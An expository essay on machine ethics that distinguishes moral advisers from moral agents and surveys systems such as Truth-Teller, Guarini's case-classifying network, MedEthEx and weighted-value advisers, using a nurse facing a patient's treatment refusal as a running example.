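# Moral advisers and moral agents in machine ethics: designs that separate advice from judgment

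## What is the difference between a moral adviser and a moral agent?

Machine ethics is the study and building of machines that take moral considerations into account. It differs from the ethics of technology, which concerns what people may do with their tools. In the early essay collection *Machine Ethics* (2011), Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson illustrate the difference with two vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary vacuum and is responsible for where it goes. A robot vacuum moves on its own, and nobody could supervise its every move without losing the benefit of having it, so any safeguards have to be built into the machine.

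A moral adviser is a system, or part of one, that offers moral input to whoever decides. A moral agent is the person, system or component that judges an action right or wrong and acts on that judgment. The Andersons hope for machines that make correct ethical decisions by themselves, but a machine can also take moral considerations into account only to help someone else decide. Songhorian (2025), in *Ragionamento morale e intelligenza artificiale*, likewise treats AI as a tool for human moral deliberation separately from AI as a potential moral agent.

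Philosophers often ask more of a moral agent than this. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of ethical machines that researchers have built or specified, reports the philosopher Kenneth Himma's definition, which requires a moral agent to be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Himma thinks this takes consciousness, which the machines of the time did not seem to have. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a related problem for the whole field of machine ethics. On a weak notion of machine ethics, "having an ethics" amounts to very little, while on a strong notion there may be no machine that has one.

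For a division of labour the thin definition is enough, I would say, were it not that even the thin one needs some defence.

The dilemma in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is about what a machine must be like inside to have its own ethics. A hospital that lets a machine decide what to do when a patient refuses medication faces the simpler question of who determined what happened to the patient, and on whose advice. That question has an answer even if the machine has no inner life. Anderson and Anderson reply to their critics along these lines in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They hold that an ethical machine makes ethical decisions and acts on them, though in a different way from humans, and that the people who designed and built it are to blame if it behaves unethically.

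### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor proposed the best-known classification of ethical machines. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) uses "agent" so broadly that even a wristwatch can qualify.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine, for example, must hand over the right amount and check that the money is there. It does both without representing theft or fairness, because its designers have already done the moral thinking.

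An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what should be done, even when its principles conflict. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* can do this too, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for mental states that are about something). The standard example is a normal human adult.

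*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) draws a slightly different line between the last two kinds, in which a full moral agent can decide its own criteria for right and wrong. An explicitly ethical system only applies criteria, so its developer or deployer has to make sure the system's reasoning is sound.

Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because implicit ones are too modest a goal and full ones may never exist. In 2009 he still called a sophisticated explicit agent futuristic. The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues suggests that simpler ones were not so far off. They included only systems with an explicit sensitivity to ethical variables, in Moor's sense, and found 48.

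Moor's categories sort machines by whether a machine's ethics comes from its effects alone, from its designer, or from its own reasoning. They do not separate advisers from agents, because they do not specify what a machine does with its conclusions. An explicit ethical agent could print its conclusion on a screen and do nothing more, and Moor allows that a computer might serve as an ethical adviser.

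Moor also gives a reason why someone might want a machine only to give advice. He argues that a machine can be competent to make a decision even when it would be inappropriate to let it decide. A robot might be perfectly able to choose a person's next meal, and she might still, with good reason, prefer to choose for herself. Moor does not think humans should always decide, though. He believes people were too biased or too disorganised to distribute relief fairly after Hurricane Katrina, and he thinks it might be wise to let a machine decide in such cases.

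### Suggesting, judging and acting

A medical case helps distinguish a moral adviser from a moral agent. A patient who understands her condition refuses a treatment her doctors recommend, and her nurse is inclined to accept the refusal.

Under US Veterans Affairs guidance, set out in InFocus' *When Patients Refuse Treatment* (2005), staff must respect a patient's refusal if her capacity to decide is not in question, even if they think she has chosen badly. They may still question her decision and try to persuade her. The guidance therefore allows the nurse to let the matter rest or to talk to her again, and does not settle which he should do.

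Suppose now that he has help. A reappraising adviser might remind him that he reopened a similar refusal last month and suggest that he reconsider today's decision, without suggesting what he should decide. A recommending adviser would tell him that he ought to try again to change the patient's mind, but would leave him to do it. A moral agent in his place would reach its own conclusion and act on it, by returning to the patient, leaving her in peace or calling the doctor.

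Suggesting that someone reconsider a judgment, giving a verdict (a statement that an action is right, wrong, permitted or required), and acting on a verdict are three different acts. People often run them together because a conscientious person does all three within a minute, but they can go wrong in different ways. A verdict is mistaken if the action it calls right is wrong. A suggestion to reconsider can be good advice even when the original judgment is correct, since a nurse may think it over and keep his view with better reasons. A suggestion usually fails because it is pointless or because suggestions come so often that he stops listening. Acting has consequences for the patient, while a suggestion or verdict has none until somebody follows it.

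Leaving the patient in peace is also an action. Tolmeijer and colleagues, discussing keeping machines from acting in disputed cases, note that a decision not to act has a moral dimension too. If the nurse does nothing, he has acted on the judgment that the patient's refusal may be accepted.

Some machines also act without making a judgment of their own. A cash machine that refuses an overdrawn customer is applying a judgment its designers made years before. By the definition above, it is not a moral agent, even if Moor's vocabulary allows calling it one.

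### What researchers have built

The same survey shows that by 2020 machines already differed in which of these acts they performed. Tolmeijer and colleagues collected 49 papers describing 48 machines and sorted them by what each contributes. Some papers only work out how to represent an ethical theory in a form a computer can use, or how to choose among such representations. Others describe systems that produce an output, which the survey classes as either "judgment provision" or "action selection/execution". A system that provides judgments takes a scenario with some possible actions and rates an action, either as acceptable or not, or on a scale from very ethical to very unethical. A system that selects actions picks the best of several or rules out those that are not acceptable enough.

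Action selection was the commonest contribution. In about 15% of the papers the machine judges and leaves the acting to a human.

That figure probably understates how many of these systems keep a human in charge. The action selection category includes both machines that carry out the chosen action and machines that assign it to a person, and the second kind is, in the nurse's terms, a recommending adviser. The survey also has no category for systems that suggest reappraisal. It lists Bruce McLaren's program for engineering ethics under judgment provision, although Anderson and Anderson count McLaren among those who are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

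The classification shows what designers meant their systems to do. It is weaker evidence of what the systems achieved, because more than half of the papers included no evaluation or only an informal one.

The survey's closing discussion describes a finer scale for decision support. A system might only summarise the available data, or it might interpret the data, list the possible actions, or suggest or preselect the action it rates best. Reappraisal does not fit neatly on this scale either. An adviser that reminds the nurse of last month's patient supplies a fact and no option, but it does so to make him reconsider a judgment he has already made.

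### Where the split can fall

So far the adviser has been a machine and the agent a human, but designers have divided the roles in two other ways.

A moral adviser is a machine that gives a person moral advice. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes one that would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth imagined as a standard for moral judgment. Unlike Firth's observer, it would take into account the principles and values of the person it advises, who would still make the decision. Susan Leigh Anderson recommends building machines that advise people before attempting autonomous moral agents.

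In the second arrangement, a person or a committee advises a machine. On a ward, a care robot might deal with refusals while an ethics committee reviews and corrects its conduct. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture, GRACE, in which the "Moral Advisor" may be a human overseer or an expert committee. This advisor has the final authority on moral guidance, which is more than the word "adviser" suggests.

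In the third arrangement, machines fill both roles. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Jiminy, an adviser for an artificial agent. In a smart home, for instance, the agent may have to act in real time, when nobody can consult the people with a stake in its behaviour. Jiminy therefore holds a symbolic model of each stakeholder's norms, and a software stand-in argues for each stakeholder. Jiminy first checks how the arguments affect one another, which may be enough to resolve the dilemma. If it isn't, Jiminy combines the stakeholders' norms and tries again. If that also fails, it applies rules that determine whose norms take precedence in that context. Jiminy's output is a set of actions consistent with the result of the debate.

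By the test of the three acts, Jiminy gives verdicts and the agent it advises acts on them. Neither does the whole job of a moral agent, but together they do, and to a resident of the smart home they are one machine that judged and acted. Splitting the roles inside a machine may make its conduct easier to explain or correct, but the people it affects still deal with the machine directly, whereas the nurse stands between an advisory program and his patient.

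### Reflective equilibrium

Suggesting that someone reconsider a judgment makes sense only if reconsidering can improve it. The usual account of how it can is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments about cases to one another until they agree. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed the method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as dominant in moral and political philosophy.

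The method starts from considered judgments, those a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for general principles that would explain these judgments and apply to new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person may revise either one.

The nurse's case illustrates the method. He thinks he is right to accept today's refusal without further discussion and was right to reopen last month's. He also believes that like cases should be treated alike. If the two refusals are alike, he cannot consistently hold all three views. He may decide that he pressed last month's patient too hard, or that he is giving up on today's too easily. Or he may find a difference, such as that last month's patient was terrified of the anaesthetic and today's is calm. He can then keep both judgments and adopt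 a better principle, that a refusal made in fear deserves a second conversation. The method doesn't determine which of these he should choose, so an adviser can, at least on the face of it, point out the tension without taking a side.

Philosophers distinguish narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow kind, a person matches principles to their initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide kind, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology or personal identity, and can give up any initial judgment. Taken literally, the wide kind is impossibly demanding. Rawls compared his theory of justice with only a few familiar alternatives, which he regarded as a step towards the ideal. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that their artificial adviser would help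 people reach both kinds.

No adviser can reach reflective equilibrium on the nurse's behalf, because principles and theories count only so far as they persuade the person deliberating. Beliefs that agree with one another can also be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a person can meet every condition for a considered judgment and still be grossly and confidently mistaken. An adviser that works only from the nurse's own values could therefore make all his judgments agree and still leave him wrong about the patient.

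## How can a machine suggest that a judgment be reconsidered without giving its own?

An adviser needs something to compare today's decision with before it can point out a tension in the nurse's judgments. That could be the risks of what he plans to do, a similar case, one of his own earlier verdicts, or the reasons he gives. Researchers have built or proposed a system for each, and these differ a good deal in how much moral opinion their designers must build in.

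### Commenting on a plan

In the early 1980s Perry Miller, a physician and computer scientist at Yale, built a program called ATTENDING that commented on an anaesthetist's own plan. Most medical expert systems of the period took in facts about a patient and returned a diagnosis or a treatment. An anaesthetist using ATTENDING entered the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and the proposed anaesthetic. The program compared the risks of each choice in the proposal with those of the alternatives and printed a few paragraphs of comments. The comments might support most of the plan but raise a doubt about one drug, and the anaesthetist could ignore them.

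This is the right order for reappraisal, since nobody can reconsider a judgment they have not yet made, but it does not keep the machine's opinion out. ATTENDING could object to a drug only because its builder had rated that drug as riskier than another for such a patient, so its objection was a medical opinion given after the doctor's own. A moral critic built the same way would need ratings of moral risks. Suppose the nurse enters a plan to accept the refusal and leave it there, and the machine comments that patients sometimes refuse because they have misunderstood something, and that a second conversation takes ten minutes. The comment contains no verdict, but the nurse can easily tell that it is a suggestion to talk to the patient again.

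A critiquing program also cannot find a fault that its ratings leave out. A program that covers only drugs and airways would find no fault with a technically flawless plan for an operation the patient had never agreed to.

### Laying cases side by side

A program needs less opinion of its own if it compares the case at hand with another. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995) describes a program that explains how two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth are alike and how they differ. McLaren and Ashley modeled it on casuistry, the practice of reasoning from case to case, which medical ethicists had recently revived.

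Truth-Teller takes as input a pair of cases already coded as networks of labelled links, rather than written in prose. The links record who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else the decision affects, their relationships, the possible actions, and the reasons for each. In one example, Victor is a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled, and he wonders whether to admit his inexperience. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit.

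The program works in four phases:

1. *Alignment.* It matches the reasons in the two cases. The client's right to know about Victor's inexperience and the other teams' claim to have the rules enforced are different reasons, but both fall under fairness, so the program links them. Terry's reason to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case.
2. *Qualification.* It tags each reason by how much is at stake, how much trust and duty the relationship involves, and whether the reason is principled or altruistic. One reason counts as stronger than another if more is at stake, or if it is ahead on at least one of the other tags and behind on none.
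3. *Marshaling.* It works out how comparable the cases are and selects the similarities and differences to present.
4. *Interpretation.* It turns the selection into English.

For Victor and Terry, the output gives reasons on both sides. Victor has a stronger reason to tell the truth in one respect, because a client trusts a lawyer more than opposing players trust a coach. Terry has a stronger reason in other respects, partly because children may learn from him and partly because Victor might tell the truth just to earn goodwill. The output gives no verdict on whether either man should speak. When the second case is Josh, whom a murderer asks for the address of his intended victim, the output describes the two dilemmas as hard to compare, because a life is at stake only in Josh's.

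McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade twenty of these comparisons, on randomly chosen pairs of cases, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. On a scale from 1 to 10, the program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The ethicists also graded two unlabeled comparisons by people, one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor, which averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than the weaker human one on all three measures. In a second test, the ethicists graded five comparisons of Victor's case with different partners as a set, and the program's averages rose to 6.7, 6.9 and 7.0.

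The result is respectable for 1995 but thin. Two human texts are too few for a baseline, and they dealt with different pairs of cases from the program's, as McLaren and Ashley acknowledge. One of the graders, Carson Strong, had also devised the case-comparison procedure that McLaren and Ashley hoped the program would eventually support. Several graders complained that Truth-Teller did no "what if" analysis. It treats the facts as fixed, which is a real gap for reappraisal, since a nurse reconsidering a refusal is likely to ask what he would do if the patient were less frightened or the treatment riskier.

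It also has no way to record the user's verdict. It can show that two dilemmas are alike, but it cannot detect that the user has judged them differently, so the user has to notice that a judgment needs another look.

McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, starts from a single dilemma and retrieves past cases and ethical principles that may be relevant. Its cases come from engineering, where a professional board publishes its decisions. McLaren tested whether the program retrieved the principles and cases that the board had cited, and it did better than ordinary text-search programs. Susan Leigh Anderson (2007), in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, writes that McLaren's adviser, unlike her own, informs the user "without reaching a decision". However, a list of precedents passes on the opinions of whoever decided them, so it won't reveal an error that the board has made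 consistently for decades.

A recent successor shows how easily such a tool slides towards a verdict. Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, use a language model to extract roles, principles, obligations, actions and other elements from the text of an engineering case, with a person reviewing each stage. Their worked example is a case about an engineer who used AI in design work without the competence to check it. The program extracted more than 130 items, identified two tensions between principles and two conflicts between obligations, listed five courses the engineer could have taken instead, and compared the case with 23 precedents. All of this leaves the judgment to somebody else. But the program also filed the case under a pattern whose name contains the word "violation", and the tool's stated purpose is to help ethics committees determine whether professionals acted ethically. The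 example does not show how well the program would do on an open question, because the text it processed already included the board's conclusions.

### Finding the judgment that sits oddly

Neither of McLaren's programs identifies which of a person's judgments should be reconsidered. Work by the philosopher Marcello Guarini suggests how a machine might. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), he trained a small neural network to classify situations as permissible or impermissible. In every situation, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a motive, a consequence or both. The network receives a case one phrase at a time, then gives an output near 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible.

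Guarini trained a network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. In four of the training cases, someone killed a person and was freed from an imposed burden as a result, and he labelled all four impermissible. In four others, someone allowed a person to die with the same result, and he labelled those permissible. The test set held 33 new cases of each type, and the network classified all 66 in line with the labels. It also classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, although it had never trained on a case without a motive or a consequence. A correct classification here means only that the network followed the pattern in Guarini's labels, and the cases involve only two people and two actions, killing and allowing to die.

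Guarini chose the labels with Judith Jarvis Thomson's famous thought experiment in mind. In it, music lovers kidnap you and connect your body to a sick violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Many people think you may walk away. Some of them also think abortion after rape is wrong, because they believe abortion kills while walking away only allows a death. Some of these people change their minds once they see how alike the two situations are. Guarini wanted to know how a person can judge two cases differently and still be ready to find them similar.

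The network offers a possible answer. Before it produces an output, it represents each case as a list of 24 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 24 dimensions. Permissible cases form one cluster there and impermissible cases another. To measure how far a case lies from a cluster, Guarini used the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)],

where x is the case, m is the average of the cluster and S is its covariance matrix, which records how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. A case can be many units from the average and still count as close if it lies in a direction in which the cluster is stretched out.

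In one notable case, Jill kills Jack, who stands for the fetus, to be free of an imposed burden, and so escapes nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it was trained to, but by Mahalanobis distance the case lay closer to the permissible cluster. According to Guarini, killing counts against an action throughout the network and freedom from a burden counts in its favour, but killing weighs less in the space where the distance was measured than in the final output. The number of permissible cases cannot explain the result, because the cases involving freedom from a burden were split evenly between permissible and impermissible.

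A mismatch of this kind could signal that a classification deserves another look. Guarini conjectures that such cases may show where people are open to changing their minds. He does not test this on people, and he grants that another measure of distance might give different results. The mismatch also does not show which answer is right, because the position of the point and the final output come from two stages of the same network, and there is no reason to trust the earlier stage more. The network cannot produce reasons for either answer, so a further process would have to turn the signal into advice.

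### The contrast-case procedure

What that further process should do follows from a rule that Guarini defends about arguments from analogy. There is no contradiction in calling one of two similar cases permissible and the other impermissible. The trouble starts when someone accepts that the cases are morally similar, treats them differently, and cannot point to a difference that matters. Contrast cases are pairs that invite this challenge, because they are alike in most respects and have received different verdicts. As a procedure, the idea takes in a new judgment and a record of earlier ones:

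1. Find an earlier case that resembles the new one in most respects.
2. Compare the two verdicts. If they agree, stop.
3. Look for a difference between the cases that would justify the different verdicts. If there is one, stop.
4. If there is none, show the person both cases and suggest that they look at both judgments again.

In the nurse's situation, the machine finds last month's patient in step 1. She also understood her condition and refused a treatment that her doctors recommended. In step 2, it finds that the nurse reopened her refusal but is about to accept today's patient's. If the notes show in step 3 that last month's patient was terrified of the anaesthetic and today's is calm, the procedure ends without alerting him. If they show only that last month's refusal came in the morning and today's at the end of a twelve-hour shift, the machine shows him both cases in step 4, without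 suggesting whether he was too insistent last month or is giving up too easily now.

Steps 1 and 3 depend on someone's moral choice that fear matters and the time of day does not. A designer can return part of that choice to the nurse by having the adviser, in step 3, present the pair of cases and ask him what the difference is. This also fits Guarini's rule better, because the rule requires whoever treats the cases differently to cite a difference. However, the procedure would interrupt him more often, including when the notes already contained the explanation.

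Guarini's reason for comparing only two cases, rather than having a computer check every judgment the nurse has ever made, is partly that a full check could take too many steps. With 100 cases, there are 100³, or a million, possible statements of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". Testing just 100 of those statements for consistency by going through every combination of true and false would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, and the universe is about 10¹⁷ seconds old. A machine might find shortcuts, but if it then reported only that accepting the refusal made the nurse's judgments more coherent overall, he would have nothing to assess. He can argue with a specific earlier case and an account of the apparent differences.

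Step 2 of the procedure misses mistakes that the nurse makes consistently. If he wears down every patient who refuses, his verdicts always agree and the adviser never makes a suggestion. The procedure also doesn't help when people disagree with each other. Guarini points out that one person may treat a precedent as decisive while another thinks the differences outweigh the similarities, and both positions are coherent. The procedure can also raise false alarms when the difference that mattered was something the nurse saw in the patient's face and nobody wrote down.

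### Do people reconsider when they see the pair?

The procedure is pointless if people ignore step 4. The 2026 experiments in *Fallible but improvable* tested something similar without a machine adviser. After a pilot with 148 people and an exploratory study with 451, 1,313 participants in the confirmatory study judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then answered again under one of three conditions. One group saw the cases separately, as before. Another saw the two cases of each pair together on one screen. The third group was first shown their original answers and asked whether these were consistent, and then saw the paired cases together.

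In the first round 62% of the pairs received inconsistent answers. The table shows what became of those pairs in the second round.

| Inconsistent pairs after the second round | Separately again | Together | Together, after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully resolved | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Reduced but not resolved | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| More inconsistent | 7% | 7% | 5% |

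Across all three groups, 46% of the inconsistent pairs became fully consistent, and in 37% the two answers came no closer.

For the design of an adviser, the comparison between the columns matters more than the totals. Asking people again, with no hint that the cases belonged together, resolved 38% of the inconsistencies, and showing the pair on one screen added 14 percentage points. The study's planned test used the sum of the gaps across all five pairs, which fell by an average of 38% with joint presentation and 23% without it. The difference is statistically significant but small (Cohen's d of 0.27). So a fair part of what a contrast-case adviser achieves might come from a plain request to think again, which requires no moral knowledge.

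The explicit prompt resolved no more pairs than joint presentation alone. It did better on the score, at 48% against 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). People who openly recognised their inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some recognised it and left it alone, while others reduced it without openly recognising it. An adviser that shows the nurse his two patients side by side may therefore have done most of what it can do, and also telling him that he has contradicted himself might do little more than irritate him.

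These figures measure whether a person's answers agree, and a person can make them agree by giving up the better one. The researchers also decided in advance which cases were morally equivalent. A participant who left a pair of answers in conflict may have been stubborn, or may have seen a difference that the researchers thought irrelevant.

### Asking for reasons

All of the comparisons so far need a second case, but the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that needs only a conversation. They modelled it on Socrates because they wanted people to become better at moral reasoning, which a machine that supplied answers would not achieve. The user would defend a judgment, and the assistant would respond mostly with questions, such as what evidence supports a factual claim or what the user means by an important word. It would also point out conclusions that do not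 follow, supply relevant facts and warn of common biases. The moral prompter that Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen imagined would also ask questions, but as part of a system that goes on to recommend answers.

Suppose the nurse explains that the patient has made up her mind. The assistant might ask how he knows, and whether the patient could describe in her own words what will happen without the treatment. It might ask whether "made up her mind" means she weighed the options or stopped answering. Any of these questions could uncover a mistake that the contrast-case procedure would miss, because they work even if the nurse has never dealt with a refusal before or has handled every one badly.

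Questioning has its own weakness, which is that it tests how well people defend their judgments. A nurse who argues well may answer every question and still be wrong about his patient, while one who argues badly may give up a sound impression because he cannot put it into words. Lara and Deckers proposed the Socratic assistant without testing it in an experiment, so there are no results to compare with the figures for paired cases.

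### Turning the check on the adviser

A designer who wanted a Socratic assistant today would probably start from a language model, and a model's own moral answers can be inconsistent too. Such inconsistency is useful to software testers, who often work with programs whose correct outputs nobody can list in advance. Ethical advice is an extreme example. Testers can instead ask the same question in different words and check whether the answers agree. *SaGE* (2024) applies this method to moral questions, scoring a model's consistency without a list of correct answers. In one of its examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, gave inconsistent answers to sentences that meant the same thing.

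*Incoherent by Design* (2026) uses a more demanding test. Its prompts keep the ethical stance fixed and vary the scenario only slightly, so a change of moral theory cannot explain a change of verdict. The models were still inconsistent with their earlier outputs.

This is a practical fault in an adviser. If a language model carries out the contrast-case procedure, it has to judge which earlier case is similar and which differences matter, and it may flag the nurse's two patients on Monday but not on Tuesday. Running the check several times would expose some of this instability. Having a fixed program choose the relevant features would remove much of it, but would bring back the narrowness that the ethicists disliked in Truth-Teller.

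If a model calls an action permissible under one wording and impermissible under another, and both wordings describe the same situation, at least one answer is wrong, though the test does not show which. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of good advice. A model that always advised staff to keep pressing patients who refuse treatment, whatever the wording, would get a perfect consistency score.

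## What changes when the adviser recommends an answer?

McLaren's programs compared cases and left the judgment to the user. An adviser that recommends an action can recommend the wrong one, so its designers need a source of right answers. They have drawn on ethicists, the user's own values, surveys and moral theory, and each source puts a different amount of moral judgment into the machine.

### Learning a rule from agreed cases

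MedEthEx, a program from the mid-2000s, addresses the nurse's question of whether to accept a competent patient's refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition. The team thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they wanted a rule for settling the conflicts. They took three duties from a standard work of medical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: to avoid harm (nonmaleficence), to do good (beneficence) and to respect the patient's autonomy.

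The two possible actions, trying again and accepting the refusal, each get a score on every duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the professional believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation, is under no outside pressure (including lack of money), and is free of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. With three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that either is or isn't fully autonomous, there are 18 possible cases, and the team trained the program on four of them.

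| The patient refuses | Try again (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Accept (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
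| chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| simple surgery on a large facial growth, because, his doctor believes, the growth has left him depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The learning method was inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. The team made the negative examples by swapping the two actions in each training case. The result was a set of four conditions. The program prefers one action to the other if at least one of these is true of it:

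- It is ahead by 3 or more on autonomy.
- It is behind by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.
- It is ahead by 1 or more on harm and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It is ahead by 3 or more on benefit and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.

Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or the loss of a great benefit. Across all 18 cases, the health worker should accept the refusal in 11 and challenge it in 7.

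The rule gave the answer the team considered correct in all 14 cases it had not been trained on, but eight of those answers follow from the antibiotic case alone. Anyone who may accept a fully autonomous refusal that will kill the patient may surely accept one that harms him less. The team took its correct answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist, whose views it took to reflect a general consensus. The test therefore shows that a rule learned from four well-chosen examples can reproduce one body of expert opinion on a narrow question. It doesn't show whether that opinion is right or whether nurses would decide better with the program.

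MedEthEx takes on a good deal of moral judgment, since it presents one action as ethically preferable whatever the user values. But it scores the nurse's answers to its questions, so it leaves him the hard task of noticing whether a patient has understood her situation. If he reports that today's calm patient has, and that nobody is pressing her, the advice is to accept her refusal, however ill she is. If last month's patient had an irrational fear of the anaesthetic, her refusal was not fully autonomous, and the advice would have been to try again as long as the treatment could prevent some harm. The contrast-case procedure would only have prompted him to say how the two patients differed.

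A companion paper, *MedEthEx* (2006), presents the program as a first step towards machines that deal directly with patients. Anderson and colleagues started with an adviser for four practical reasons. An adviser can serve a small group of people in a limited range of situations, the public will accept it more readily, its users can supply the information it needs, and it can hand a decision back when ethicists disagree. For that last reason, MedEthEx names an action only if its rule ranks that action above the alternative.

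### Adding up the user's values

An adviser can also take its values from the person it advises. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, argue that software tailored to its users would preserve the plurality of moral values and increase users' autonomy by helping them overcome their psychological limitations. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, describes the proposal's four subsystems. A monitor supplies morally relevant information about users' surroundings, a prompter alerts them to morally important situations, an adviser nudges them towards what they should do, and an observer follows their behaviour. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, add that the monitor would also track users' condition, including stress and lack of sleep. The prompter's questions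 would include whether users expect to feel shame or remorse.

Before giving any advice, the system shows the user a list of values, such as fairness, legality, keeping promises and not harming others, and he gives each a weight between 0 and 1. Savulescu and Maslen's example is someone who cares very strongly about not harming others (weight 1), a bit about the law (0.5) and not at all about the environment (0). The system then scores each available action on each value, from 1 if the action fully upholds it to −1 if it fully compromises it. The obvious way to combine the two is to multiply and add:

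total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each w is a weight and each s is a score.

Suppose this user finds chemicals leaking from a factory into a stream. Option A is to climb the fence and shut the valve, and option B is to report the leak and wait several days for an inspector. The scores are illustrative.

| | Not harming | Legality | Environment | Total, legality at 0.5 | Total, legality at 0.1 |
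|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shut the valve | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B: report and wait | −0.2 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

With the original weights, A scores (1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × −1) + (0 × 1) = 0 and B scores (1 × −0.2) + (0.5 × 1) + (0 × −1) = 0.3, so the adviser recommends waiting. If the user lowers the weight of legality to 0.1, A scores 0.4 and B scores −0.1, so the adviser recommends A. The recommendation flips when the weight of legality falls below 0.35. It also flips if legality stays at 0.5 and the user gives the environment any weight above 0.15. Few people could say with confidence whether their own weight for the environment is 0.1 or 0.2.

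The user chooses the weights, but someone else must decide that trespassing scores −1 on legality, or that a few days of leaking chemicals counts as only a slight harm. These decisions are partly moral judgments, and the user sees them only if the adviser shows its working.

Adding weighted scores has another problem. Anderson and colleagues rejected fixed weights for MedEthEx because they cannot express how the duties are related, and two of the training cases support this. Let h be the combined weight of avoiding harm and doing good, and r the weight of respecting autonomy. In the antibiotic case, the ethicists favoured accepting the patient's refusal. Accepting is 4 points behind on each of the first two duties and 3 ahead on autonomy, so it wins only if 3r > 4h, which means h must be less than three quarters of r. In the chemotherapy case, they favoured trying again to persuade the patient.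 Trying again is 2 ahead on each of the first two duties and 2 behind on autonomy, so it wins only if h > r. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so a user who agreed with the ethicists about both patients would get advice he rejects about at least one of them. A designer could avoid this by giving fully autonomous refusals a much higher score, but the designer would then be making a moral decision for the user and hiding it in the scoring.

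Savulescu and Maslen's adviser would recommend answers and also prompt users to reconsider their own judgments. In a passage that Klincewicz quotes, they note that sleep deprivation and high testosterone make people more likely to favour whatever maximises overall benefit. An adviser that detected either could warn the user that his present view of its advice may not match his more enduring principles. The warning gives those principles priority over his present judgment, and Klincewicz objects that the principles may be wrong. Sometimes maximising overall benefit is the right thing to do, and the warning would then discourage it.

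The system would also adjust the weights to match what the user does. If he repeatedly puts legality before fairness, legality gains weight relative to fairness. A nurse who accepts refusals too quickly at the end of every long shift could therefore teach the system that he cares little about his patients' welfare, even while it warns him that he is tired.

### "If these are your principles"

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial adviser gets its values from the same source, and they say more about what kind of statement its advice is. Firth's "ideal observer" was part of a theory about what moral claims mean. On this theory, calling an action right means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. The observer is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, knows every non-moral fact, and can hold them all in mind at once.

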